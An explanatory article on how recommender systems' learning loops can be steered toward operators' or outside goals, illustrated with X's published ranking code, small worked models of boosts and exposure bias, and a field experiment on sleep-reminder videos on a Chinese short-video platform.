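# Recommender systems that keep learning but steer what people see toward other goals: how to detect, measure and correct it

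## How a recommender learns and where an outside goal enters

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. Recommender systems fill the YouTube home page, arrange Amazon's search results and sort Instagram timelines. Most large ones learn from their own use through a learning loop, in which the system shows some items, records how people respond, updates its model and shows items again.

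An exposure distribution is the breakdown, by topic or source, of everything the loop has shown a group of users over a week, such as the shares that were sport, news or posts from accounts that pay for reach. Users' interests shape that distribution, but other things can too. The operator may want advertising revenue or sales of its own products, a government may want fewer election posts, and a health agency may want more notices about vaccination. An external objective is a goal that shapes what people see, other than the welfare of the person who sees it. A steered loop responds to its users as its engineers intended but still settles on an exposure distribution that leans toward an external objective. The term does not imply secrecy or harm.

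The feed alone rarely reveals whether a loop is steered, partly because an outside goal can get into the machinery at several points.

### One request through a feed

X, formerly Twitter, publishes much of the code behind its "For You" feed, which makes it unusually easy to see how its recommender works. A release in May 2026 showed the stages of a request. On 13 August X added the working weights, the visibility filters and the code that trains the model, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. X said the purpose was to let people work out for themselves "whether a platform is limiting their reach", as quoted by Hutchinson (2026) in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*.

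A request begins when someone opens the feed. The system fetches the accounts the user follows and the user's recent engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, replies, likes and viewing time. The largest platforms hold hundreds of millions of items, and no single ranking model can evaluate all of them for every request, as Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) note in *Agentic AI*. Platforms therefore run a search that uses little compute to find candidates, then a ranking model that uses more compute to order them.

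X's public notes on its code (2026) describe two main sources of candidate posts. Thunder holds recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. Phoenix searches everyone else's posts. It represents the user and each post as lists of numbers, multiplies the user's list by each post's list entry by entry, adds up the products and retrieves the posts with the highest totals. The model learns these numbers from past interactions. According to De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, this idea became dominant between 2006 and 2010, in the era of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings.

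The search returns a few thousand candidates, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

For each remaining post, a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) then predicts how likely the user is to like it, reply, repost it, copy its link or follow its author, and how likely they are to mute, block, report or tap "not interested". It makes about sixty predictions, a few of which are amounts, such as seconds of viewing, rather than probabilities. A weighted sum combines them into one score.

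The system then adjusts the scores. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. Another step spreads similar posts apart. The system then selects 50 posts, runs visibility checks that may drop some of them, and displays 35. A refresh within the next three minutes can draw on the same pool of scored posts, so anyone collecting evidence from the feed may not get independent observations from two quick refreshes.

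The last steps are logging and retraining. The system records what the user did. New likes and replies enter the user's history, where they can change the next batch of candidates. When the operator later retrains the model, the same records also change its predictions for other users.

De Pasquale and colleagues list several known distortions in these records, two of which matter most for steering. Under exposure bias, a missing click may mean that the user had no interest in the item or that the system never showed it. Under position bias, items near the top of a list draw attention whether or not they deserve it. Anything that pushes an item up the list therefore also affects the data from which the next model learns.

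Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, extend the loop to include users' beliefs and tastes. What users engage with affects what the system shows, what it shows may affect their beliefs and tastes, and those affect what they engage with next. Only the first link is in the algorithm. Their review found some evidence for all three links, mostly of small or context-dependent effects, but no study that had measured the whole loop among real users of a recommender.

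### The score, with and without a boost

A short formula captures the scoring step and leaves room for an outside goal:

score(u,i) = Σ wₖ · pₖ(u,i) + b · 1[i is promoted]

Here u is the user, i is the item, and k numbers the actions the model predicts, so k might be 1 for a like and 2 for a reply. The term pₖ(u,i) is the predicted probability that user u will take action k on seeing item i, and wₖ is the weight the operator gives that action. The sign Σ means "add up over all the actions". In the last term, b is the size of the boost, an addition to the ranking score beyond what the model predicts for the user. The expression 1[i is promoted] equals 1 if the operator has promoted item i and 0 if not. When it is 0, the score is the weighted sum that X publishes.

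In X's August 2026 configuration, a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a follow 4, a reply 5 and a copied link 20. The negative weights were much larger: −31.2 for a block, −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for a mute and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take that action, and the sum does not include counts of likes or reports already received. Some coverage, including Hutchinson's *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026), wrongly presented the weights as points per action, and a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). X's engineers added a note to the code on 14 August to explain how the weights work, as Antipov recounts. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to affect the total at all.

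This example works through the arithmetic for three invented posts. It uses X's August weights for just three actions, to keep it short, and gives post C a boost of 0.07.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P("not interested") | Score without boost | Score with boost on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.0010 | 0.1068 | 0.1068 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.0010 | 0.0818 | 0.0818 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.0005 | 0.0484 | 0.1184 |

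A's sum is 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.020 − 43.2 × 0.0010 = 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.0432 = 0.1068. The boost changes the order from A, B, C to C, A, B without changing any prediction about the user.

How far a boost moves an item depends on the gaps between scores. C needs a boost of more than 0.0334 to pass B and more than 0.0584 to pass A. A boost of 0.03 would not change this user's order, but it could reorder the feed of someone whose scores are closer together. So an observer could find a shift in some accounts and none in others even though b is the same for everyone.

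Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts that have no boost, because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves that order unchanged. This is easy to forget when an operator revises the weights. Operators do this often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted after Twitter's first code release in 2023. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's running commentary on X's releases, followed the weight of "not interested" from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in early December. Over the same period, the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty shrank from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times. If the operator scales up all the weights but leaves a fixed boost b unchanged, the boost gets weaker.

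### Five places where an outside goal can enter

Each row of the table gives an invented example.

| Entry point | What the operator changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate pool | Which items receive a score at all | A shop's search retrieves its own brand first and few rival products. |
| Action weights | wₖ | A marketplace raises the weight of a purchase because it earns a commission. |
| Boost | b and the list of promoted items | A video service adds a fixed amount to the score of films it produced. |
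| Training label | The outcome that pₖ predicts | A news app trains its model on minutes read, since minutes carry advertisements. |
| Rules after ranking | The order or contents of the finished list | A health notice takes the first slot whatever its score. |

The candidate pool is the easiest of the five to overlook. An item that the search never retrieves is never scored, so the pool can be slanted even if the ranking formula is neutral. Operators can also add items at this stage to serve an outside goal. X lists separate candidate sources for advertisements, accounts to follow and prompts, alongside the two that supply ordinary posts.

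Weights are harder to interpret, because every feed must have some and no set of them is neutral. In the table of three posts, doubling the weight of a like to 1 puts B ahead of A, 0.1818 to 0.1568, without any boost. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* cites a reading of Twitter's 2023 formula by Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist. In his reading, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered counted as much as 75. Such weights favour conversation, but it is not clear from them whether the operator wanted conversation for its users' sake or for its own. Weights can also discourage reply bait. Mick reports that X now has labels for such posts and that predicted replies to a labelled post no longer count toward its score, but he could not confirm from the public code that the final switch was on.

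One of X's boosts is, strictly, a change to a weight. For original posts, the code raises the weight of a reply from 5 to 20 when the user and the author follow each other. This adds almost nothing to a post that the user is predicted to ignore, whereas a true boost adds the same amount whatever the prediction.

True boosts come in several forms. Twitter's 2023 code, as CSMaP's analysis highlighted, could double or quadruple the scores of posts by paying subscribers. Multiplying a score by m is the same as adding (m − 1) times that score, so it helps most where the predictions are already favourable. In the example above, doubling C's score would lift it to second place and quadrupling it to first. X's boost for new authors targets a position in the feed. In August it could raise one post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers toward the score around slots 15 and 16. By December, on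 Mick's reading, the limit was 50,000 followers. Some boosts bypass the formula, such as when TikTok staff have promoted chosen videos by hand.

A recommender's training label can change without any visible change to its ranking formula. YouTube made the best-known change of this kind around 2011–2012, when it moved from click-through rate to watch time and session length as its main targets. The system still ranked videos by a predicted number, but that number now represented something different. Someone who compared only the weights before and after such a switch could miss it, and someone who examined the logs would find a model that predicted its new target well.

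Rules applied after ranking determine the final feed. In X's code, the module that places advertisements sorts the ranked posts by whether they are safe for a brand to appear beside, and it can reorder ordinary posts so that each advertisement is next to compatible content. Suggested accounts go in slot 6. The ranking model is not involved in either decision, so testing it alone would detect neither.

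Published code is limited evidence about any of the five. Some of X's parameters vary between experimental groups, and at least one switch is missing from the public version. The code shows what the operator can do to a feed, but only exposure data can show what a particular user saw on a particular day.

### Engagement, stated preference and welfare

Calling a goal external requires saying what would have been in the user's interest, and "what users want" can mean three different things. Engagement is what people do. A stated preference is what they say they want to see when asked. User welfare is how well off they are by a stated standard, such as the preferences they hold on reflection or their measured wellbeing. For example, a man who argues under political posts every evening has high engagement, but he may say he would like fewer such posts if asked. Neither his clicks nor his answer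 is enough to determine whether the arguing leaves him worse off.

Operators tend to describe their aim as serving users' preferences or welfare. Facebook (2021) wrote that its News Feed models predict "which content will matter most to each person". But a model has to learn from some recorded signal, and it is an assumption that this signal reflects what matters to people. Stray and colleagues list treating behaviour as preference among the recurring faults of recommender research too.

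What users engage with can differ widely from what they value. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), a study of X's feed in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, co-written by Ziv Epstein of Stanford, found that the algorithm prioritised engagement when composing the feed. The paper's title describes the resulting misalignment as "a reflection of value tensions in engagement". If that is right, a feed can drift away from its users' values just by following their behaviour, even with no boost in the formula. The study compares the feed with users' values and does not measure their welfare.

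Real systems mix the categories a little. Clicking the "not interested" button is a small stated preference, and the predicted probability of that click goes into the same sum as those of likes and replies. X also has a feed survey, which takes slot 12 when it appears.

Engagement can be an external objective. De Pasquale and colleagues observe that recommender systems make money by increasing it. An operator may treat viewing time as a rough sign of what people find worth watching, in which case engagement is a proxy, good or bad, for the user's interest. If the operator pursues viewing time because it sells advertisements, the goal is revenue, even though users chose every minute they watched. Gamba and colleagues find both explanations in the literature on why YouTube changed its label from clicks to watch time. One is that clicks had rewarded misleading thumbnails and watch time was a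 better sign of quality, and the other is that longer sessions meant more advertising. Both may be true, and they predict much the same feed as long as people value what they watch. Their predictions differ for videos that hold attention but that viewers later regret watching. Gamba and colleagues consider it unresolved whether watch time tracks satisfaction in general.

An external objective need not be bad for anyone. Facebook once raised voter turnout by pinning a message to the top of the feed. A reminder to go to sleep serves a health goal, even if it reduces viewing time on the platform. X's code contains a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that removes certain posts from recommendations, and the programmers quoted the relevant statute in a comment above it. All of these change what people see, and an investigator would measure the change in the same way as one made for profit.

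Disclosure varies just as much. A labeled advertisement openly serves an external objective. Twitter's multiplier for paying subscribers was less clear-cut. Anyone could read it in the published code, but CSMaP still asked whether posts that rose because their authors had paid should be labeled as advertising. A label informs the people looking at a post, not only the programmers and journalists who read published code.

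## Is the loop broken, or working toward another goal?

A woman who watches mostly cooking videos notices that half her feed is now about cars. The operator may be promoting cars for a sponsor, or a logging fault may have stopped the system from receiving her clicks, so it recommends what the average user watches. Her feed could look the same in either case. An engineer can fix a logging fault, but the operator has to give up the sponsor's money to end the promotion.

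A learning loop is broken when user responses are missing, stale or misread, so the system cannot learn what its engineers intended. In a steered loop, the responses reach the system intact, but an outside goal also influences what people see. A feed can be both broken and steered at once.

The first test is to change what the user does and see whether exposure changes. If the woman skips every car video for two weeks and cars become rarer, her responses are affecting what she sees. If cars don't become rarer, the loop is probably broken, though the test may have been too short, or the promotion so heavy that no response could outweigh it. A feed that does respond may still be steered toward another goal. Checking for this requires a second test that changes the suspected boost while her behaviour stays the same.

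Unequal exposure alone is weak evidence that the loop is broken or that it is working toward another goal. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that exposure would be unequal even if a system predicted users' interests perfectly, because a ranking concentrates attention at the top. Two videos with almost equal scores can get audiences of very different sizes.

### Responses that are lost or out of date

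In the simplest kind of broken loop, the system keeps ranking items but its model no longer learns from new behaviour. The fault is harder to notice when only some feedback is lost. For example, an app update might stop sending "not interested" clicks but still send likes. The feed would then keep adapting to what people enjoy but not to what they reject, so a tester who only liked items would miss the fault.

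In July 2026, X reported that its ranking algorithm had lost part of its feedback data. On 13 July its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced a "small tweak" to show people more posts from their mutuals (accounts that follow each other). "We noticed this data was missing from the algo," he wrote (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*). As a result, friends had appeared less often in replies, which had come to feel like "a battleground with people you don't recognize". Following someone back is a deliberate response to what that person posts, so a ranking system that lacks this data fits the definition of a broken loop even if it records every click.

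The cause is unclear. Birchtree's *X is a platform built for combat (they say they’re fixing it)* quotes Stevie Bonifield, a reporter who noted that Bier did not explain how the data went missing. The notes that X published with its code in May already listed mutual-follow graphs and scores among the data the system fetches for each request. The system may have fetched the data without the ranking model using it, or the data may have dropped out later.

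There is a little outside evidence that the feed changed. In *Twitter Thoughts For You* (2026), the blogger thezvi reported that accounts he followed supplied 27% of his "For You" feed in April and 37% of the first 300 items after Bier's announcement. But this is only one account, and X alters the system often. X also closed its Communities feature in April, according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026). People's feeds also differed a great deal to begin with. In February, the researcher Jonathan Stray counted 16% in his own feed, while two people who tried the same method got 5% and 11%.

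Without Bier's statement, an outsider could easily have mistaken the fault for steering. X's weights favour replies, and an operator that wanted more of them might also produce a feed full of arguing strangers. The repair is ambiguous too, because the extra weight on replies between mutuals in X's August code could be the restored signal, a new preference for friends' posts, or some of each.

### Items nobody saw, and clicks the system caused

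A loop can record every response correctly and still learn the wrong thing. Suppose a music service has shown song A 10,000 times and song B 20 times, and listeners played A 500 times and B once. Both songs were played 5% of the times they were shown. A system that learns from the number of plays will rank A far above B, show it more, and collect more plays of A. A song that the service has never shown cannot get any plays.

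The usual remedy is exploration, which means showing some items partly to learn about them. Without enough of it, early gaps in the data can last. De Pasquale and colleagues note that models trained on logs can underrate niche interests and creators with little past exposure. The same gap can hurt users, because people whose tastes the model predicts badly get less relevant recommendations and engage less.

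*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, 2023) introduces the problem with a parallel case from policing. If a prediction system sends officers to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true rate of crime, the officers record crime there, and the records support sending them back. Pagan also found that some feedback loops reduce bias, so finding a loop does not show whether errors will grow or shrink.

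In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated a recommender that trains on behaviour it influenced. Their 100 artificial users had fixed tastes and each chose one item per round, with ten new items added every round. Each choice depended on how good the item looked to the user and on its place in the list. An item in tenth place had about 16% of the weight it would have had in first.

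The study tested four common ways to choose recommendations: by what was popular, what matched a user's known interests, what the user's friends had chosen, and what a model of past behaviour predicted. It also included a random recommender and an ideal one that ranked items by their true value to each user, for comparison. The systems either trained once, after 50 rounds, or started after ten rounds and retrained every round on all the data so far.

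To see whether people were becoming more alike, the researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and measured how much their choices overlapped. With only one round of training, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the level under ideal recommendations. With repeated training, all four methods pushed the overlap above that level, and it kept rising without a matching gain in the value users got from their choices. Users who got less value generally had more overlap with the user they were paired with.

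The systems in that simulation counted choices they had influenced as evidence of taste, and nobody was using them to sell a product. The lack of a gain in value is less surprising than it sounds, because the simulated users already knew on average 98% of an item's value to them before choosing, so recommendations could add little. A preliminary attempt by Chaney and colleagues to reweight the data raised the value users got and reduced the excess similarity, which suggests that the training data was at least part of the cause.

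Better predictions would not necessarily stop a feed from narrowing. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) dropped the assumption that tastes are fixed. They represented a user's interest in each item as a number that changes every time the system shows the item. The number moves one way if the user clicks and the other way if not, by a small amount that differs between items. The researchers called an interest "degenerate" if it drifts without limit from where it began.

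The main simulation had 100 items, showed five at a time and ran for 5,000 steps. A recommender with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests made those interests drift faster than two recommenders that learned by trial and error did. A recommender that picked items by how quickly interest in them would change caused the fastest drift, and random recommendations caused the slowest. Under every method except random choice, both the feed and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items.

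Exploration could slow the drift, but adding only a little random noise to the perfect recommender sped it up, because the noise uncovered items with even stronger self-reinforcement. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift. Continually adding items to the catalogue worked better. One of the trial-and-error methods, which had to try every new item first, nearly stopped the drift even when the catalogue's growth was slowing. The other needed steady growth to do the same. With the recommenders that had perfect knowledge, the drift continued at every growth rate tested.

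Much of this follows from how Jiang and colleagues modeled the user. They proved that if interest in an item reinforces itself in this way, showing the item endlessly will, under mild conditions, make that interest drift without limit, whoever chooses the item. Their results indicate which designs would speed up this drift but do not establish that real people behave this way, and the researchers acknowledged that nobody can observe interests directly. For diagnosis, the useful result is that a system with accurate predictions and no outside goal can produce a narrow feed.

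An investigator's findings can also depend on whether they examine individual users or all users together. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes earlier research in which recommenders led individuals to explore more widely while concentrating total demand on fewer items. An investigator who checked only individual feeds could find more variety than before and miss the concentration.

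### A small model of a boosted category

The following model is an illustration, with invented numbers. It shows how a boost and a learning defect can interact.

A promoted category, say car videos, has a share x of everything the system shows. When a car video appears, users click it ρ (the Greek letter rho) times as often as they click other videos. If ρ is 0.8, a car video draws 80% as many clicks per showing as the rest. The category's share of all clicks, c, is then

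c = ρx / (ρx + 1 − x)

In the next round the system gives the category the share its clicks earned, plus a fraction b of everything else:

next share = c + b(1 − c)

In this model, b is a fraction of exposure, not an addition to a score. With x at 50%, ρ at 0.8 and b at 0.05, the category gets 44.4% of clicks in this round and 47.2% of exposure in the next.

The share stops changing when the next share equals x. To find that point, it is easier to follow the exposure left for other videos, which is (1 − b)(1 − c) in the next round. Substituting the formula for c gives

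1 − x = (1 − b)(1 − x) / (1 − (1 − ρ)x)

Cancelling 1 − x from both sides leaves (1 − ρ)x = b. If b is smaller than 1 − ρ, the share settles at b/(1 − ρ); otherwise, the category eventually takes the whole feed. With b at 0.05, the share settles at 25% when ρ is 0.8 and 50% when ρ is 0.9. Users' responses still affect the result, since a modest rise in how often they click doubles the category's exposure. Without the boost, though, the share would shrink toward zero in both cases.

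A frozen system does not respond to ρ. If its last working model gave cars 50%, the boost raises that to 52.5%, and it stays there however much users like or dislike cars.

When ρ is exactly 1, users like car videos as much as anything else, so the system has no difference in taste to learn. Suppose car videos start with 50% of the feed and the boost gives them 5% of the other videos' exposure in each round. Their share reaches 52.5% after one round, 61.3% after five and about 70% after ten. If the boost then ends, the share stays at 70%. Cars now draw 70% of the clicks because they fill 70% of the feed, so the clicks don't lead the system to show fewer of them.

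Exposure correction adjusts the training data for how often the system showed each item. In this model, the system divides each category's clicks by its showings before comparing categories, so the earned share becomes ρ/(1 + ρ). When ρ is 1, exposure is 52.5% while the boost lasts and returns to 50% when it ends.

The table gives the share at which each system finally settles, starting from 50%. The boost is 0.05 where there is one.

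| System | No boost, ρ = 1 | No boost, ρ = 0.8 | Boost, ρ = 1 | Boost, ρ = 0.9 | Boost, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 50% | 50% | 52.5% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Learning, with exposure correction | 50% | 44.4% | 52.5% | 50% | 47.2% |
| Learning, without exposure correction | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 25% |

The system in the last row is both steered and broken. It responds to users and has an outside goal, but it also counts the clicks generated by its own promotion as evidence of popularity. The steering therefore compounds, because each round's boost raises the clicks from which the next round starts. With ρ at 1, the same boost that adds 2.5 percentage points with exposure correction eventually dominates the feed without it.

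In the columns where ρ is 1, a frozen system and a well-corrected one have identical shares, both with and without the boost. An investigator therefore cannot tell them apart just by switching the boost on and off, and has to change users' behaviour as well.

Real systems fall between the last two rows. A ranking model that trains on every showing, whether or not the user clicked, estimates something close to clicks per showing, so it already makes part of the correction. A popularity list built from raw click counts is closer to the bottom row. One platform can use both, and only field evidence can show how long a real boost lasts.

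### A sound goal with uneven feedback

Exposure can also skew when the operator wants what is best for users and the system is learning successfully. A man may enjoy a lecture on tax law and an angry post about parking equally but reply only to the post, so the system gets more information about the post than about the lecture.

Dai, Flanigan and colleagues (2024), in *Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?*, analysed this with a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of repeated choice among options of unknown value. Each item has a value to the user and a feedback rate, which is the chance that showing it produces a reaction the system can record. The system's goal is to maximise value to the user. All the algorithms they studied are "no-regret", meaning their average shortfall against the best single item shrinks toward zero over time.

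They proved that when an item's feedback rate rises, some such algorithms show it more, some show it less, and others show it about equally often. A higher rate can reduce exposure if, for example, the algorithm repeats an item until somebody reacts. An item with a feedback rate of 0.1 then needs ten showings on average, and one with a rate of 0.5 needs two, so the item with the lower rate gets more exposure. An algorithm that gives every item a fixed block of showings before choosing again removes that difference. An engineer who checked only for regret could approve either algorithm.

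Equal exposure would not make the visible reactions equal. If the system shows two posts 1,000 times each, and their feedback rates are 0.02 and 0.10 reactions per showing, it will record about 20 reactions to one and 100 to the other. Dai and colleagues worry that creators would see such numbers and make more of whatever provokes people. Other users would see the reactions too, which could make the whole platform more hostile.

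The proofs concern idealised algorithms, so they do not establish how large the effect is on any particular platform. Dai and colleagues cite a 2023 empirical study by Agan and colleagues of content from people similar to the user. In that study, when such content drew reactions at a different rate from other content, standard learning algorithms linked how often it appeared to whether it came from the user's own group.

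This case fits neither heading well. The system has no external objective, and its data is incomplete because people do not react to everything they value, not because a fault destroyed it. One could still call it a design flaw, because the operator could have chosen an algorithm less sensitive to feedback rates. To check for it, an operator could make reactions easier on a random selection of posts, for instance with a one-tap button, and separately ask users how much they valued what they saw. If exposure shifts while the ratings stay level, the feedback rate is the likely reason.

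### Changing one thing at a time

Both tests need time. Suppose the uncorrected system in the model has settled at a share of 50%, with ρ at 0.9 and b at 0.05, and users then lose some interest in cars, so that ρ falls to 0.8. The share will eventually drop to 25%, but it is still 47.2% after one round, 38.1% after five and 31.2% after ten. A tester who stopped after the first round might mistake a slow loop for a frozen one.

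An operator can change either the boost or the behaviour of test accounts. An outsider can change the test accounts' behaviour but usually has to wait for the operator to change the boost. In the table, "boost" means a push at any of the entry points, not only an addition to the score.

| User's behaviour changes, boost stays the same | Boost goes on and then off, behaviour stays the same | Likely explanation |
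|---|---|---|
| Exposure changes | Exposure does not change | A working loop that this boost does not steer |
| Exposure changes | Share rises, then falls back promptly | A steered loop |
| Exposure changes | Share rises and stays up | A steered loop that mistakes promotion for popularity, or users whose tastes have changed |
| Exposure does not change | Share rises, then falls back promptly | A broken loop with a boost added |
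| Exposure does not change | Exposure does not change | A broken loop, or a test that was too small or too short |
| Exposure changes, and also shifts when reacting becomes easier | Exposure does not change | Uneven feedback, possibly with a goal that matches users' interests |

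## How learning can make a temporary boost last

A boost can keep affecting a feed after the operator switches it off. In the model of car videos above, the promoted category kept 70% of the feed because the system had counted clicks that its own promotion produced. A shift can last because the system trains on such clicks, because users' tastes move toward what the feed shows them, or because creators make more of whatever the ranking rewards. An operator would need a different check for each cause.

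| What changed during the boost | Why the shift continues | What the operator could check |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It trained on responses to boosted items | Retrain a copy without the data from the boost and compare the two feeds |
| Users' tastes | People now choose the category more often | Show the category to a random sample of users before and after, and compare how often they click |
| The supply of items | Creators still make what the boost rewarded | Count new uploads and look at the feeds of people who joined later |

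The best evidence on retraining comes from a large field experiment. Most of the evidence on tastes and supply comes from theory, simulation or creators' descriptions of their own work. A shift can also last because of choices users made during the boost. For example, an experiment on X found a lasting change in the accounts people followed.

A system's record of someone can differ from what that person now likes. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, describes someone who reads about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring and the reader moves on, but the feed may keep showing content about the illness. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) found in simulations that repeated rounds of recommendation made the recommended items more popular on average and moved users' recorded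 tastes away from the genres they started with. A profile consists of past behaviour, some of which the system prompted, so a changed profile does not prove that the person has changed.

### The sleep-reminder experiment

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign whose stated aim was to reduce unhealthy late-night use of one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the campaign boosted videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time to sleep. The videos were generally under 30 seconds long.

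The platform randomly assigned 10% of its registered users to a treatment group. When a user in this group opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the system added a fixed amount to the scores of the reminder clips. The platform did not tell the researchers the size of this boost, which is b in the scoring formula. A clip still had to outscore other videos to appear. Once a boosted clip appeared, the system switched off the boost for that user, so nobody received more than one. The other 90% had the ordinary ranking throughout.

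The researchers drew a random sample of 200,000 people who were active on the first day, half from each group. Reminder clips reached 18.48% of the treatment group and 2.26% of the control group, where they could still appear through the ordinary ranking. Among people who never opened the app at night during the campaign, the rates were almost equal (1.87% and 1.78%), and the two groups used the app about equally. This is good evidence that the boost worked only during the intended hours.

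People in the treatment group stayed up later. During the campaign, their night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and their total use 2.18% higher. These averages include the four-fifths of the group who never received a reminder. If the boost affected only the people who received a clip because of it, their night use rose by about 93% and their total use by 13.5%.

The researchers then followed both groups for eight more weeks. The table shows the treatment group's use relative to the control group's. The figures for the campaign week differ slightly from those above because this analysis groups the data by week.

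| Week | Night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | +13.82% | +2.07% |
| 1 | +6.93% | +0.86% |
| 2 | +6.14% | +0.80% |
| 3 | +6.02% | +0.97% |
| 4 | +4.95% | +0.94% |
| 5 | +4.41% | +0.94% |
| 6 | +4.80% | +0.85% |
| 7 | +4.15% | No clear difference |
| 8 | +3.60% | No clear difference |

Half of the effect on night use disappeared within a week of the campaign, and the rest faded slowly. The evidence for a lasting rise in total use is weaker. In three of the six weeks after the campaign in which the researchers report a rise, it was significant only at the 10% level.

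The feed also changed, and the next table shows selected categories whose share of recommended videos rose or fell. The changes are relative, so a 3.89% rise took games from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07%.

| Category | Share in control group | Change in campaign week | Change over next eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | +3.85% | +3.89% |
| Astrology and fortune-telling | 0.18% | +2.95% | +3.03% |
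| Anime and comics | 3.19% | +2.19% | +2.45% |
| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +1.46% | +0.58% |
| Sports | 1.83% | +1.20% | +1.34% |
| Rural life and agriculture | 3.25% | −1.21% | −1.47% |
| Cars | 2.33% | −1.47% | −1.79% |
| Current affairs | 0.61% | −1.83% | −1.29% |
| Books | 1.26% | −2.42% | −2.41% |

Games gained more than celebrity entertainment, which lost over half of its gain once the campaign ended. A category could lose share and still be recommended more often, because people were watching more videos. Book videos lost the most share, but the system recommended 1.2% more of them during the campaign. It recommended 0.8% fewer in the following weeks. Some of the smaller changes are less certain than they look, because the standard errors treat each user's days as independent, although one person's days tend to be alike.

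### Had the system missed what people wanted?

According to Luo and colleagues, the system underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos before the campaign. It therefore showed them few such videos, which gave them few chances to show their interest. The reminders gave them a chance, and the system learned from what they did.

The researchers set this out in a small model. Let m be the system's estimate of the best share of celebrity content for a group of users, and θ (theta) the share that would really suit them best. After a period of use, the estimate becomes

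new estimate = (1 − ω)m + ωθ

where ω (omega) is between 0 and 1 and is higher when the period's data are more informative. Changing the feed is costly, so the platform does it only if the estimate has moved by more than some threshold.

Suppose, for illustration, that m is 0.10, θ is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.05. In an ordinary week ω is 0.1, so the estimate moves to 0.13 and the platform leaves the feed unchanged. During a boost ω is 0.5, so the estimate moves to 0.25 and the platform changes the feed. The change remains after the boost ends, and users watch more because the feed is now closer to what suits them. A boost improves the system's knowledge in this model, but distorts it under the assumptions of the car-video model in the previous section.

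The threshold is a simplification, and the researchers do not claim to have measured it. Their evidence comes from the feeds of people who liked celebrity content before the experiment, where they calculated how often each category had appeared alongside celebrity entertainment. Categories that had appeared alongside it more often gained more share, which would be odd if the extra viewing were only a reaction to the clips themselves. But a learning system would also serve more of these categories if the users' tastes had changed, so we cannot tell from the new mix whether the feed or the users' tastes changed first.

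People also became more likely to play what the system recommended. The rate rose in nearly every category, for example by 1.26% for games and 1.18% for celebrity entertainment during the campaign, so a move from one category to another does not explain the rise. Luo and colleagues suggest that the system got better at choosing particular videos, such as more suitable game videos for a user who likes games. Users becoming more willing to watch could explain the rise just as well.

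The researchers tested whether the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrity content. If the clips had, play rates should have risen most in the related categories, but the researchers found no clear sign of this (p = 0.23). They acknowledge that the clips could instead have strengthened people's attachment to the whole platform. Live-stream viewing, which the short-video recommender does not control, did not change in any week, which counts against that explanation.

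Another test gave weaker support than the researchers suggest. They expected the system to learn most about people who had been receiving a moderate amount of celebrity content, and split users into five groups by how much they had received. The share of such content rose by 1.13% and 1.71% in the second- and third-highest groups, by 0.62% in the two lowest, and hardly at all in the highest. This pattern fits the prediction, but none of the differences from the highest group was statistically significant.

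The size of the effect is also hard to explain. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day, and the boost changed at most one of them. Luo and colleagues call the effects unusually large for so small a change. Both groups used the same platform, so anything the shared parts of the model learned would have affected the control group too and made the measured difference smaller. The lasting difference must therefore come from either the system learning about individual users or a change in the users themselves. A single response to a short clip gives the system little to learn from, but the clip may have led to more viewing that night, which would have provided much more data.

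Habit is another possible explanation. People who stayed up late for a week may have kept doing so, which would fit the finding that night use remained higher for longer than total use. Luo and colleagues reply that a habit would repeat old viewing patterns instead of changing the mix across 38 categories. But the platform's ranking takes the time of day into account, so later viewing alone might change the mix. They measured categories by the day, not by the hour, so their published figures do not rule this out.

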